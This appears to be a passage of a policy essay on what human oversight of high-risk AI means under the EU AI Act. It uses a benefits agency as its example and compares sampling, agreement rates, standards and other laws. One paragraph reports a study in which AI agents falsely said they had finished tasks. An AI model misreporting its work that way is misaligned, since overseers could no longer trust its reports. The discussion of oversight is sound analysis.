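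Defenders of individual review can answer that this is an argument against bad review. The ICO's criteria are meant to stop an agency from counting those 68 seconds as real review, and the red candidates in its case study show that it is willing to check whether a reviewer did more than click. That is a fair answer, but real review takes time. At 20 minutes per file, caseworkers would need more than 3,300 hours for 10,000 claims. An agency with 500 hours cannot do that, and if the law required a human to review every claim, the reviews would probably be nominal.

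With the same 500 hours, caseworkers could spend an hour on each of the 500 refusals, long enough to read the payslips and telephone the claimant. All the disputed refusals would then reach someone who could change them. In the UK, the agency could let the model grant claims alone, with the Article 22C safeguards for people who think they have received too little. In the EU, it would need a law authorising those grants.

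The plan depends on caseworkers disagreeing with the model as readily when they can see its answer as they did in the blind study, where they disputed half of its refusals. If they could see the model's answer while reviewing all 500 refusals and overturned only ten, the agency would have good reason to suspect that most claimants had not received a real review.

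## The case that oversight means people able to intervene

On a third reading of Article 14, a benefits agency's overseers can leave most files unopened as long as they know the model's weaknesses, have time to act, and can stop or undo any decision. Baum and Laux take roughly this view, and Gaube and colleagues come close to it. An agreement rate helps these overseers understand the model, but it doesn't measure their ability to intervene, which is what the article concerns.

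Suppose two agencies buy the same model and measure the same 95% blind agreement rate. The first has three trained overseers who can hold any letter, reopen any old decision and switch the model off. The second has never given anyone access to those controls. A supervisor who received only the agreement rates could not tell which agency had people able to intervene.

One objection is that people who are able to intervene may never do so. If the three overseers at the first agency never open a file and receive no warnings, the seasonal worker is refused just as at the second. Article 14 partly answers this objection because overseers must also be able to monitor the system and detect faults. They need some way to learn which decisions to examine, and sampling can provide one. On this reading, sampling is a tool for overseers, and there must still be overseers able to act on the results.

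### What Articles 15 and 72 already cover

An agreement rate fits more naturally under other parts of the Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, after release providers must run a monitoring system that collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance and compliance throughout its life.

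If a good agreement rate also satisfied Article 14, a provider that had complied with Articles 15 and 72 would have almost nothing left to do about human oversight. Courts are reluctant to read a law in a way that makes one of its articles pointless, and the Court of Justice often prefers the reading that gives a provision practical effect. Article 14(2) supports the same conclusion because it directs oversight in particular at the risks that remain after the provider has met requirements such as accuracy, and a 95% agreement rate does not address the 5% of cases where the model and the reviewers disagree.

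The documentation requirements also treat oversight separately from accuracy. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, points out in its article *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) that the technical documentation must contain an assessment of the oversight measures. Accuracy results alone would not provide that assessment.

The agency can reasonably reply that one piece of evidence can serve several duties. Article 72 supports this reply. Its second paragraph, reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 72* page, requires that monitoring data allow the provider to evaluate "continuous compliance" with the whole section of the Act that contains Article 14. Legislators therefore expected monitoring data to help show whether oversight works.

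Agreement figures could therefore be relevant to Article 14 even if they belong under other articles. But they must bear on oversight to count as evidence of it, and a supervisor can learn nothing about oversight from a figure that is identical at an agency with overseers and an agency without them. Monitoring data would be relevant if they included how often overseers intervened, how long that took and how many wrong decisions they corrected. An agency could collect these data alongside its monthly agreement rate.

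Comparing Article 14 with Articles 15 and 72 makes it likely that Article 14 requires something besides good performance. This argument from overlap is fairly weak on its own, though, because laws can repeat the same requirement. Articles 14 and 26 both mention monitoring, for example, and nobody concludes that one of them must mean something else. The wording of Article 14's fourth paragraph is stronger evidence, because all five abilities it lists belong to people.

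The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, says in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that oversight cannot make up for a badly designed system. It adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not go into production. An agency whose model gets three claims in ten wrong would fail on that ground, even with an excellent team of overseers.

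### The five abilities, one at a time

Overseers must first understand what the model can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. An agreement rate helps with this more than with the other abilities, provided the overseers receive it. In its example of an automatic system for granting aid, Spain's AESIA (2025) wants the responsible officials to get plain-language information about how accurate the predictions turn out to be and whether similar families get similar results. That information could include an agreement rate for each type of claimant.

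However, overseers learn nothing from a report that only managers read. The agency could test what the overseers know by asking them which claims the model handles badly and comparing their answers with the study. AESIA recommends assessing whether staff have absorbed their training. The EDPS says an organisation should re-evaluate its oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

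The second ability is awareness of automation bias. A blind agreement rate can't show it, because reviewers who never saw the model's answer had no chance to rely on it. The blind study does give the agency a baseline for how caseworkers decide without help, and the EDPS recommends periodically testing operators without the system for much the same reason. Deliberately planting errors in the model's output and checking whether reviewers catch them would give more direct evidence. Both AESIA and the EDPS recommend some form of this.

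Interpreting an output correctly is a different skill from reaching the same result. Suppose the model gives a claim a score of 0.9. A caseworker might read this as a 90% chance that the claimant is ineligible, although the vendor designed the score only to rank claims. Caseworkers could misunderstand every score and still agree with the model on 95% of claims.

AESIA suggests explanations that state what would have changed the result. Suppose the seasonal worker earned €9,000 in three summer months and nothing else that year, but the model counted this as €36,000 a year. The explanation might be that the model would have granted the claim if yearly income had been below €14,000. A caseworker who knows the worker earned only €9,000 can see that something has gone wrong, whereas "refused: income too high" might have seemed plausible.

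In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) ask providers of recruitment software what information and tools they give overseers to interpret its output. As evidence, they suggest examples of what the tools produce. Those examples would show that explanations exist, but finding out whether overseers understand them requires showing overseers a few and asking what they mean. Punzi and colleagues also say that a provider that builds on another company's closed language model may lack the technical information to explain its own product, and the deployer may then struggle to oversee it.

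The fourth ability, to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, depends on authority and time. Ordinary logs show these no better than percentages do. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, treats "was a human able to intervene?" as a question of fact about whether someone had the necessary authority and enough time to act at a particular moment. A log that records only that the model refused a claim at 14:02 is not enough to answer that question. The agency would also have to record who was on duty, what that person could change, and when the refusal took effect.

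Janssen excludes statistical properties of many decisions, such as an agreement rate, from this argument. Even a complete record would be only evidence towards Article 14, because someone could falsify it or the overseer could be incompetent. So far the argument rests on logic. Janssen has designed an experiment in which panels of experts try to answer such questions from different kinds of record, but has not reported results.

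It is easier to check whether overseers have enough time. Suppose refusals go out after two days unless an overseer stops them, and the agency relies on overseers to read each one first. If 500 of 10,000 monthly claims are refusals, about 25 arrive every working day. Reading them at 20 minutes each takes more than eight hours, so a single overseer would fall behind and some refusals would go out unread. The EDPS checklist includes limiting the workload for each shift and giving overseers no other tasks while they oversee.

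Reviewers who work from a monthly sample will often find a mistake after the decision letter has gone out, so the power to reverse a decision matters most for them. An agency can test that power by tracking a few corrected claims. It would record how many days passed between the reviewer finding the mistake and the claimant being paid the missing money, and whether other claimants with the same problem were paid too.

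The last ability is to stop the system, and an agreement rate can help overseers decide when to do that. Suppose that each month the agency has caseworkers re-decide 400 random claims without seeing the model's decisions, and it stops the model if agreement falls below 93%. If the true rate stays at 95%, there will be a false alarm about once every three years. If the true rate drops to 85%, the agency will almost certainly stop the model in the first month.

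The best evidence that people can stop the model would be a drill in which overseers halt it on an ordinary day and the agency checks what happened to the claims in the queue. Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state, and for a benefits office a complete shutdown might not be safe if it also delayed payments to existing claimants. AESIA therefore pairs the stop mechanism with a plan for keeping the service going. The EDPS wants overseers to have "stop-the-line" authority without risk of reprisal. An overseer who expects to be blamed for late payments may not stop the system.

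An agency that already reviews a monthly sample would have to add something for each ability:

| Ability | What the sampling programme would need in addition |
|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Results by type of claim, sent to the overseers; new training after each update |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training on the tendency; some reviews with the model's answer hidden and some with it shown |
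| Interpret the output | Reviewers who also read the model's explanation and record whether it fits the file |
| Disregard, override or reverse | Written authority to change any decision; enough hours; a procedure for reopening past claims and finding similar ones |
| Stop the system | A threshold set in advance; a named person who can act on it; staff to decide claims by hand meanwhile |

### Checklists, experiments and a missing pass mark

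In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum compare two ways an auditor could check these things. One is a checklist, with which the auditor confirms, for example, that someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much, that the overseer has had adequate training, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap and familiar from other kinds of audit. But the agency with no real overseers could pass much of it by issuing training certificates and installing a button that nobody has permission to press. It is also hard to decide where the list should end, since an auditor could always add another item about skills or shift lengths.

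The other way is to run an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions. This measures oversight itself, but it needs people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one office may not hold in another. The agency would also have to decide whether to repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. The benefits agency could use a checklist to establish whether overseers have permission to reverse a refusal, but it would need an experiment to learn whether they recognise a refusal that should be reversed.

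Even a good experiment needs a pass mark, and the Act doesn't set one for "effectively overseen". Requiring overseers to catch a minimum share of the model's errors wouldn't be enough, because they could meet that requirement and still add more errors than they remove. Suppose the model gets 100 of 10,000 claims wrong and the overseers correct 60 of those errors. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they create 99 new errors, and the agency sends out 139 wrong decisions instead of 100.

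A cap on the errors that remain has the opposite fault, because this model would meet a cap of 100 in 10,000 with no overseers at all. Requiring overseers to improve on the model's own results avoids both problems, but a very accurate model leaves little to improve, so the experiment would need a great many cases to detect the difference. All of these measures count a family that loses its rent money the same as one that receives €5 too little.

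A single agreement score would also fit badly with a legal article that adjusts oversight to risk and context. Langer and colleagues suggest that public bodies may need stricter oversight than private companies, and that people who oversee hiring or credit scoring may need training in moral reasoning. Some outcomes have no clear right answer to grade against. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so an overseer who corrects a model by one definition may make it less fair by another.

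Langer and colleagues add that the lack of an agreed standard does the most harm when auditors rely on explanations that organisations construct afterwards. The agency could avoid some of this harm by writing down, before the test, what result it would count as a failure.

### How official guides treat sampling

The audit toolkit from the UK regulator, the ICO, is the official guidance that most resembles the agency's approach. Its *Human review* page lists sampling among the ways to meet the ICO's expectations. Organisations should document a test plan with the sampling method and size, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerance. The agency could use its study as such a plan almost unchanged, with a random sample of 400 claims, a target of 95% and a tolerance of two percentage points. The ICO suggests no figures, so the agency would set its own.

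The same list includes a log of overrides with reasons, and reviewers with suitable qualifications, manageable caseloads and enough independence to influence senior managers. If accuracy falls below the tolerance, one option is to return to manual review. The ICO also considers that the reviewers may be the source of the errors, and expects a process for re-reviewing decisions in case a reviewer has made a mistake. An agency that completed only the sampling part of the plan would have done a small share of what the toolkit covers. The toolkit also does not replace the ICO's draft position on spot checks.

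Sampling is one of about 40 items in the EDPS checklist. In its example, the sample is 10% of the decision logs, or 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 claims, and should include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. The checklist mentions agreement rates only between human operators. More than one person should independently oversee decisions with legal effects, and the organisation should document how often they differ. The EDPS offers the list for self-assessment and says it is not a formal test of compliance.

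For benefits, AESIA's guide gives the agency much less support for sampling than its introductory remark about intervening in every decision cycle suggests. The guide later says that high-risk uses usually need a person to validate each action, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend reviewing such uses afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In its aid example, a public official validates each family's amount individually.

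AESIA uses "human on the loop" for people who step in after the system has acted, while Baum and Laux also use it for people who can stop a decision before it takes effect. If the agency holds every letter for two days, the arrangement counts as "on the loop" under Baum and Laux's definition but doesn't clearly fit either of AESIA's categories. AESIA intends to revise the guide to reflect the 2026 amendments to the Act.

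Researchers who have turned the Act into lists of checks mostly treat oversight and accuracy separately. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into controls, which examine processes and documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of its methods for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. Five of its seven methods for robustness and accuracy are tests. One of these tests checks for drift in the data, and the agency's monthly comparison would belong in the same group.

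This classification supports the structural argument, though it comes from only one research group, which describes it as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. But one of the seven controls is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, and it's hard to see how anyone could do that reliably without testing them. Three others concern users' consent and preferences, which have little to do with the people overseeing a benefits system.

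The recruitment toolkit that Punzi and colleagues developed with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo is much more detailed, with 94 checklist items and 488 questions on Articles 9 to 15 and the technical documentation. A provider has to satisfy every item, so an excellent accuracy result cannot make up for a missing oversight measure. But the toolkit is for providers, and its sample evidence is mostly documents and technical results. The researchers leave testing it empirically to future work.

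### The European standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard could eventually give providers and authorities firmer guidance. The European standards bodies first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single standard, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft), but have since split it up. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight is now in a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, which was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from DIN, the German national standards body.

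The draft's table of contents, also from DIN, divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. This gives some support to an agency that samples past decisions, because the drafters count retrospective review as oversight. But the choice of measures appears under risk management, after headings on risk scenarios and reaction time, so a provider would probably have to explain why retrospective review is enough for a system that can cut off someone's income.

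The heading most relevant to measurement is "Testing for automation bias", which is separate from the one on awareness. If the final standard requires such tests, it will go further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness. The draft also has sections on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, on reaching a safe state, and on overload. No heading refers to agreement with human reviewers or to a target accuracy.

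The current draft could become the standard without much change. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional measure to speed up the AI standards. If the public enquiry is positive, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. A critic who pointed out a weakness in the section on retrospective review might then have to wait for a second edition to fix it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls on the Commission to make the work more open to public scrutiny.

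An international standard is also being drafted. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists February 2026 as the end of the comment period for the draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105. Following the international standard would not give a provider the legal benefit of following a harmonised European one, although an auditor might still find it persuasive.

That benefit is the presumption of conformity, which means that an authority that doubted the oversight of a system built to the harmonised standard would have to show what was wrong with it. The presumption applies only to the Article 14 requirements that the standard covers, and an annex to the draft identifies these by matching its clauses with the Act. Providers may also prove compliance without following the standard. Authorities can act against even a compliant system if it presents a risk.

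The agency would gain less from the standard than its vendor. BSI, the British standards body, describes the intended users in *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* as mainly organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An agency that built its own model would be one of these, but an agency that bought one would usually be only a deployer. The presumption would cover the system's design, but it would not show that the agency had followed the instructions, given its overseers the competence and authority that Article 26 requires, or involved anyone in a particular decision for the purposes of the GDPR. If the vendor's instructions call for overseers to read every refusal within two days, the agency still has to employ enough overseers to do it.

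## Other forms of human control in law and in proposals

Having enough overseers won't protect claimants if those overseers can't do what the rules expect. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise the official's discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and 7 require the human's input to be meaningful. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches requires.

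Green also thinks such policies can do harm. An agency can justify adopting a poor algorithm by promising that an official will check its output. When a decision goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame that official. A good agreement rate would not solve this problem, because the agency may have no good reason to use the system.

### Proof before use

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they start using it. The agency first writes a report that answers two questions, and then the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it.

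The report must first explain why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the system is. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. If the benefits agency's model had passed rigorous and transparent tests, Green would let it apply a fixed savings limit with little human involvement. Green warns that too much involvement could make such decisions worse. People would decide whether a refusal would cause undue hardship, with help from the model only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

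The agency's 95% agreement rate is some evidence that the model is trustworthy. Green would also want evidence that it is fair, and access to its source code, training data and development history.

The report must also show that people can work with the algorithm. Green requires both that the algorithm improves human decisions and that people can perform the oversight expected of them. To test this, Green recommends experiments, first with members of the public, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. Suppose caseworkers get 6% of claims wrong when they decide alone, the model alone gets 4% wrong, and caseworkers who see the model's advice get 5% wrong. The advice improves the caseworkers' decisions, which meets the first condition. But they still make more errors than the model alone, so they are not an effective check on it, and an agreement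 rate could not have revealed this.

For the second stage, Green suggests copying existing procedures. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the City Council's approval to use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on how they would use it, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could follow the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and justifies its final version in light of them. If a system adopted this way later fails, people can ask why the agency's leaders adopted it, as well as why a caseworker missed an error.

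None of the policies in Green's survey required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before use. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require this either, although the draft European standard has a heading on testing for automation bias.

The main objection to Green's proposal is that some goals of oversight are hard to test. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, supports testing where there is a workable benchmark, such as avoiding deaths and injuries. It is harder to test whether overseers protect fundamental rights, because someone first has to decide what a good outcome is. The agency might aim to refuse seasonal workers no more often than other claimants, or to make wrong decisions about both groups equally often, and a model could achieve one aim but not the other. Laux warns that a written justification may create "illusions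 of normative certainty" by making such a choice look like a technical finding.

Green's second stage is a partial answer, since a council would have to make the choice in public. But the council might still approve a system that works well for most voters and badly for the 2% of claimants who do seasonal work. Green acknowledges that properly involving the public in such decisions is still an unsolved problem.

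### Planning for overseers who fail

Laux keeps human overseers but assumes that some will lack the necessary skill, get tired, or have a reason to overlook problems. For example, an auditor who hopes to be hired again may be lenient with the company that pays for the audit. Laux therefore asks how to arrange the work so that one person's failure does less damage.

His answer comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies because democracies are built on distrust. Voters can remove politicians, and courts can overrule officials. Laux reduces Sztompka's twelve principles of democratic rule to six for the oversight of AI:

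- **Justification:** the agency gives reasons for using the system and evidence that its overseers are competent.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they don't become dependent on the organisations they audit.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, which limits the effect of one person's bias or dishonesty.
- **Limited powers:** no oversight body gains so much power that others cannot check it.
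- **Accountability in court:** people can appeal or sue when oversight fails.
- **Transparency:** the public can see how the overseers work and how well they perform in tests.

Sampled review fits this scheme well as a check on the caseworkers. A second team could re-decide a random sample of the files the caseworkers had approved, and the agency could publish the results.

Laux wrote before legislators had agreed on the final AI Act, and he left open whether oversight after the decision would satisfy Article 14. The European Parliament had proposed two additions that would have helped the benefits agency. One would have required that oversight allow "thorough investigation after an incident", which the agency could have cited to defend monthly audits. The other was that people should not interfere with a system if this would increase the risks or harm its performance. The agency could have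 used that to stop caseworkers from interfering with a model more accurate than they were. The final article contains neither addition. Legislators may have had other reasons for leaving them out, but the agency cannot rely on wording they did not adopt.

Laux's approach is weaker at making overseers competent than at keeping them honest. He expects every principle that applies to improve their incentives, but he is less certain about the effects on competence, and thinks rotation may reduce it. An auditor might spend two years learning how the model handles irregular income, then have to leave just when they could recognise the mistake about seasonal workers. Groups can also amplify their members' errors, such as the caseworkers' shared mistake about summer wages.

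### Limits that people set in advance

Green and Laux mostly discuss systems that produce one prediction or decision at a time. An AI agent plans a task and carries out many steps by itself, so a person who approved each step would be doing much of the agent's work. But someone who checked only monthly totals might not notice a problem until the harm was done.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop the anticipatory control that Baum and Laux had described. The person in charge writes what they call a normative agenda, which covers four things:

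1. what the agent should achieve, and which aims come first if they conflict;
2. what it may and may not do;
3. which values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case;
4. when it must stop and hand over to a person.

The agent then works within these limits. Afterwards, the person inspects what it did, revises the agenda and lets it continue.

In their main example, the head of a research group has an agent that answers messages and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a sensible reason, such as a full calendar. Over a week, however, it mostly turns away students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. When the professor sees the pattern, she realises that she expects students to have priority but has never written this down, so she adds it to the agenda.

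A benefits agency might use an agent that requests payslips, calculates income and drafts decisions. Its agenda could require the agent to pass a claim to a caseworker whenever the claimant's income varies sharply from month to month. A caseworker would then see a seasonal worker's claim before any refusal, even if no one had thought about seasonal workers as a group. Sampled review could help with the inspection by revealing patterns that call for a new limit.

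Baum and colleagues argue that using an agenda for an AI agent is compatible with Article 14. Overseers can monitor the agent better if they can compare its record with the agenda, and they can override or stop it at the points where it must hand over to a human. Baum and colleagues also think that the deployer could write the agenda as part of its duties under Article 26. It remains unclear whether writing the agenda would count as a substantial modification of the system, which would make the deployer a provider, with heavier duties.

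Baum and colleagues themselves raise the most immediate objection, that such a procedure can create an illusion of control. An agency could produce an agenda, a schedule of inspections and a log of revisions without anyone seriously reading the agent's record. They reply that their requirements make this pretence easier to identify, but they accept that the framework does not prevent it.

Current agents may not meet those requirements. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tested live agents and recorded eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that they had completed a task when they had not, which would mislead an inspector who relied on their reports. Baum and colleagues say that if a high-risk agent needs this form of oversight and the organisation cannot provide it, the organisation should postpone using the agent. Their account covers only a single person who supervises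 one or more agents, and they say that extending it to an institution, such as a benefits agency, would take further work.

### What existing rules require

Lawmakers have mostly chosen simpler forms of control. The last column of the table shows whether an organisation could meet each rule by having people check only a sample of cases. The UN text is still a draft.

| Rule | Who acts, and when | On which cases | Role of statistics | Would a sample do? |
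|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two qualified people, before anyone acts on a biometric match | Every match the deployer wants to act on, with exemptions | None in confirming a match | No |
| Canada's directive, impact levels III and IV | An official, during the process and at the final decision | Every decision | Testing and monitoring, in addition to the official | No |
| Canada's directive, impact levels I and II | No official has to take part in the decision | None individually | Testing and monitoring | Yes |
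| California SB 1120 | A qualified clinician, before an insurer denies, delays or changes care | Every such decision about medical necessity | Periodic review of the tool's performance | No, but insurers may automate approvals |
| California privacy regulations | A person who can interpret the output and change the decision, before it is final | Every decision that the business counts as having human involvement | Can support some exceptions to the right to opt out | No |
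| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | A reviewer or editor, before publication | Every AI-written text on a matter of public interest that appears without a label | None | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Qualified staff, after a user complains | Every complaint about a moderation decision | Platforms publish how many decisions they reverse | Probably not |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 15 | No one has to review the original decision | None individually | Platforms publish accuracy indicators and possible error rates | Yes |
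| US directive on autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators, when they use force | Not specified | Testing before use | Silent |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators, before and during use | Not specified | Testing before use | Silent |

### A person before the harm

Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's recitals, the two may work for different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough that the system's logs record both confirmations. The rule applies however accurate the system is.

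Laux criticised the 2021 draft of this rule because it gave no reason for requiring two people, and because two are almost always too few to benefit from combining their judgments. He suggested that legislators add a third person if they wanted greater competence. The final recitals justify the requirement by the serious consequences of an incorrect match for the person concerned. Two people can also be better than three at guarding against such errors, because each of them has a veto.

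Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers must both confirm a match, 4% of false matches get through, compared with about 10% if a majority of three decides. But the pair also rejects 19% of true matches, compared with about 3% for the three. In practice, more than 4% of false matches would get past the pair, because two people comparing the same two similar faces will often make the same mistake.

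The possible exemption for policing, migration and border control considerably limits this protection, because authorities in those fields are obvious users of such systems and their mistakes can lead to an arrest.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may approve care by itself, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

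This is close to the plan to send every refusal to a caseworker and let the model grant claims alone, but SB 1120 also covers partial refusals. If a doctor requests twelve sessions of physiotherapy and the software would allow four, a clinician has to make the decision. A benefits agency that copied the rule would need a caseworker to decide whenever the model would award less than the claimant had asked for, so caseworkers would also review some of the grants that are too low.

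SB 1120 also requires insurers to periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes to make it as accurate and reliable as possible, and the tool may not base its determination solely on data about a group. An agreement study could contribute to the periodic review, but it could not replace the clinician for any patient who was refused treatment.

### Human control that depends on the stakes

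Under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, since revised, Canada's federal government decides before a department uses a system how much human involvement it needs. The department fills in a questionnaire about the system, and the score places it at one of four levels, from level I, for decisions that have little or no impact and are easy to reverse, to level IV, for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects.

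At levels I and II, the system can make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points and make the final decision. Departments must test their systems and monitor the outcomes at every level. They must also give people a way to challenge a decision.

The directive therefore allows what the benefits agency would like to do under the AI Act, but only for lower-impact decisions. As part of its monitoring, a department could have staff re-decide a random sample of cases each month without anyone reading the rest. At the higher impact levels, the same sample would only supplement the official's decision.

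The questionnaire gives a system a raw impact score as a percentage of the maximum, and level III begins just above 50%. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, such as consultation and checks on data quality, can deduct 15% from the raw score. For example, the deduction would move a benefits system with a raw score of 56% from level III to level II, where no official has to make the final decision. Supporters of statistical oversight could cite this as a precedent for letting good safeguards replace the human decision-maker in borderline cases. However, the points cover a range of precautions, and a high agreement rate alone would not earn the deduction.

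Green counts Canada's directive among the policies that emphasise human discretion, and his criticism applies to its higher levels. The directive requires an official to make the final decision, but this does not show that officials make better decisions when they use the system.

### Human review as a way out of another duty

Two of the rules let an organisation choose between involving a person and accepting a different obligation. The first is in California's privacy regulations, which the state's privacy agency completed in September 2025. Their requirements for automated decision tools are due to apply from 1 January 2027. They cover businesses that use such tools for significant decisions, including those on jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. They would not cover a public benefits agency, because it is not a business.

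The regulations apply when a tool replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret the tool's output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

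This test is similar to the UK regulator's draft criteria, and reviewing only a sample of decisions fails it for the same reason. If a lender's staff analyse only some loan applications, the lender must tell the other applicants about the tool in advance, explain on request how it used the tool, and generally let them opt out.

Statistics could help an employer qualify for one of the exceptions to the opt-out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. An employer that uses a tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job also doesn't have to offer it, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Measured accuracy, with separate results for groups such as men and women, would be natural evidence of both. Even if the employer qualified for this exception, its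 decisions would still count as automated.

The second rule, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026, whereas Article 14 does not yet bind organisations. Anyone who professionally uses AI to write or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it. They can leave out the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule would cover an AI-written explanation of new income rules that an agency published, but not the agency's refusal letters, because private correspondence is not published.

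In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control requires an editor to have and use the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, merely having an editorial policy, and quickly approving a text without engaging with its content do not count as human review or editorial control.

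The Commission also excludes automated review. In one of its examples, a second AI system reviews and edits a website's AI-written articles, and a human editor then corrects the grammar. Those articles need a label. A test in which the second system agreed with human fact-checkers 95% of the time would not change this, because the exception depends on what a person did with the text.

Reviewing a sample isn't enough for the labelling exception either. Suppose an agency publishes 100 AI-written pages and an editor thoroughly checks 10 of them without finding a mistake. The 10 pages can appear without a label if the agency takes editorial responsibility for them, but the other 90 need one. The review also has to come after any substantive changes made with AI, or the organisation loses the exception.

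The Commission's examples vary in strictness. It accepts AI-generated public safety warnings that an official approves before they go out, without describing what the official must do. Since it elsewhere rules out cursory approval, the official presumably has to read each warning and check the facts. An organisation can show that its review was good enough by relying on a code of practice the Commission has assessed as adequate, or in another way. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

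The legal status of the guidelines is slightly uncertain. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, states that the guidelines will apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, lists versions in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages.

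A claimant's lawyer could still cite this definition in a dispute about Article 14, since it comes from the same Act and the Commission has not yet explained what oversight of high-risk systems involves. But Article 50(4) depends on what happened to a particular text, whereas Article 14 concerns people's ability to oversee a system. Legislators also used "human review" in one article and "human oversight" in the other, which gives the agency a reason to say that they meant different things. The definition is more useful for judging a caseworker who claims to have reviewed a file. By analogy, that caseworker would have to check the facts of the claim, not just click "approve" after a glance.

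### A person after a complaint

Large online platforms remove far too many posts for staff to read each one first. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, allows for this by requiring human involvement later, when users complain. Under Article 20, users have at least six months after a platform's decision, such as removing a post or suspending an account, to complain free of charge. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt.

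The article doesn't say that staff must decide each complaint themselves, but the second requirement makes it hard for a platform to argue that they can supervise complaint handling by checking a sample. If software rejects a complaint and no one looks at it, the platform has made that decision by automated means alone, however well staff supervise the software in general.

For the original decisions, the DSA relies on published figures. Article 15 requires platforms to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. They must also publish the number of complaints and how often they reversed a decision. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language, which can reveal that a system works much worse in Maltese, for example, than in English.

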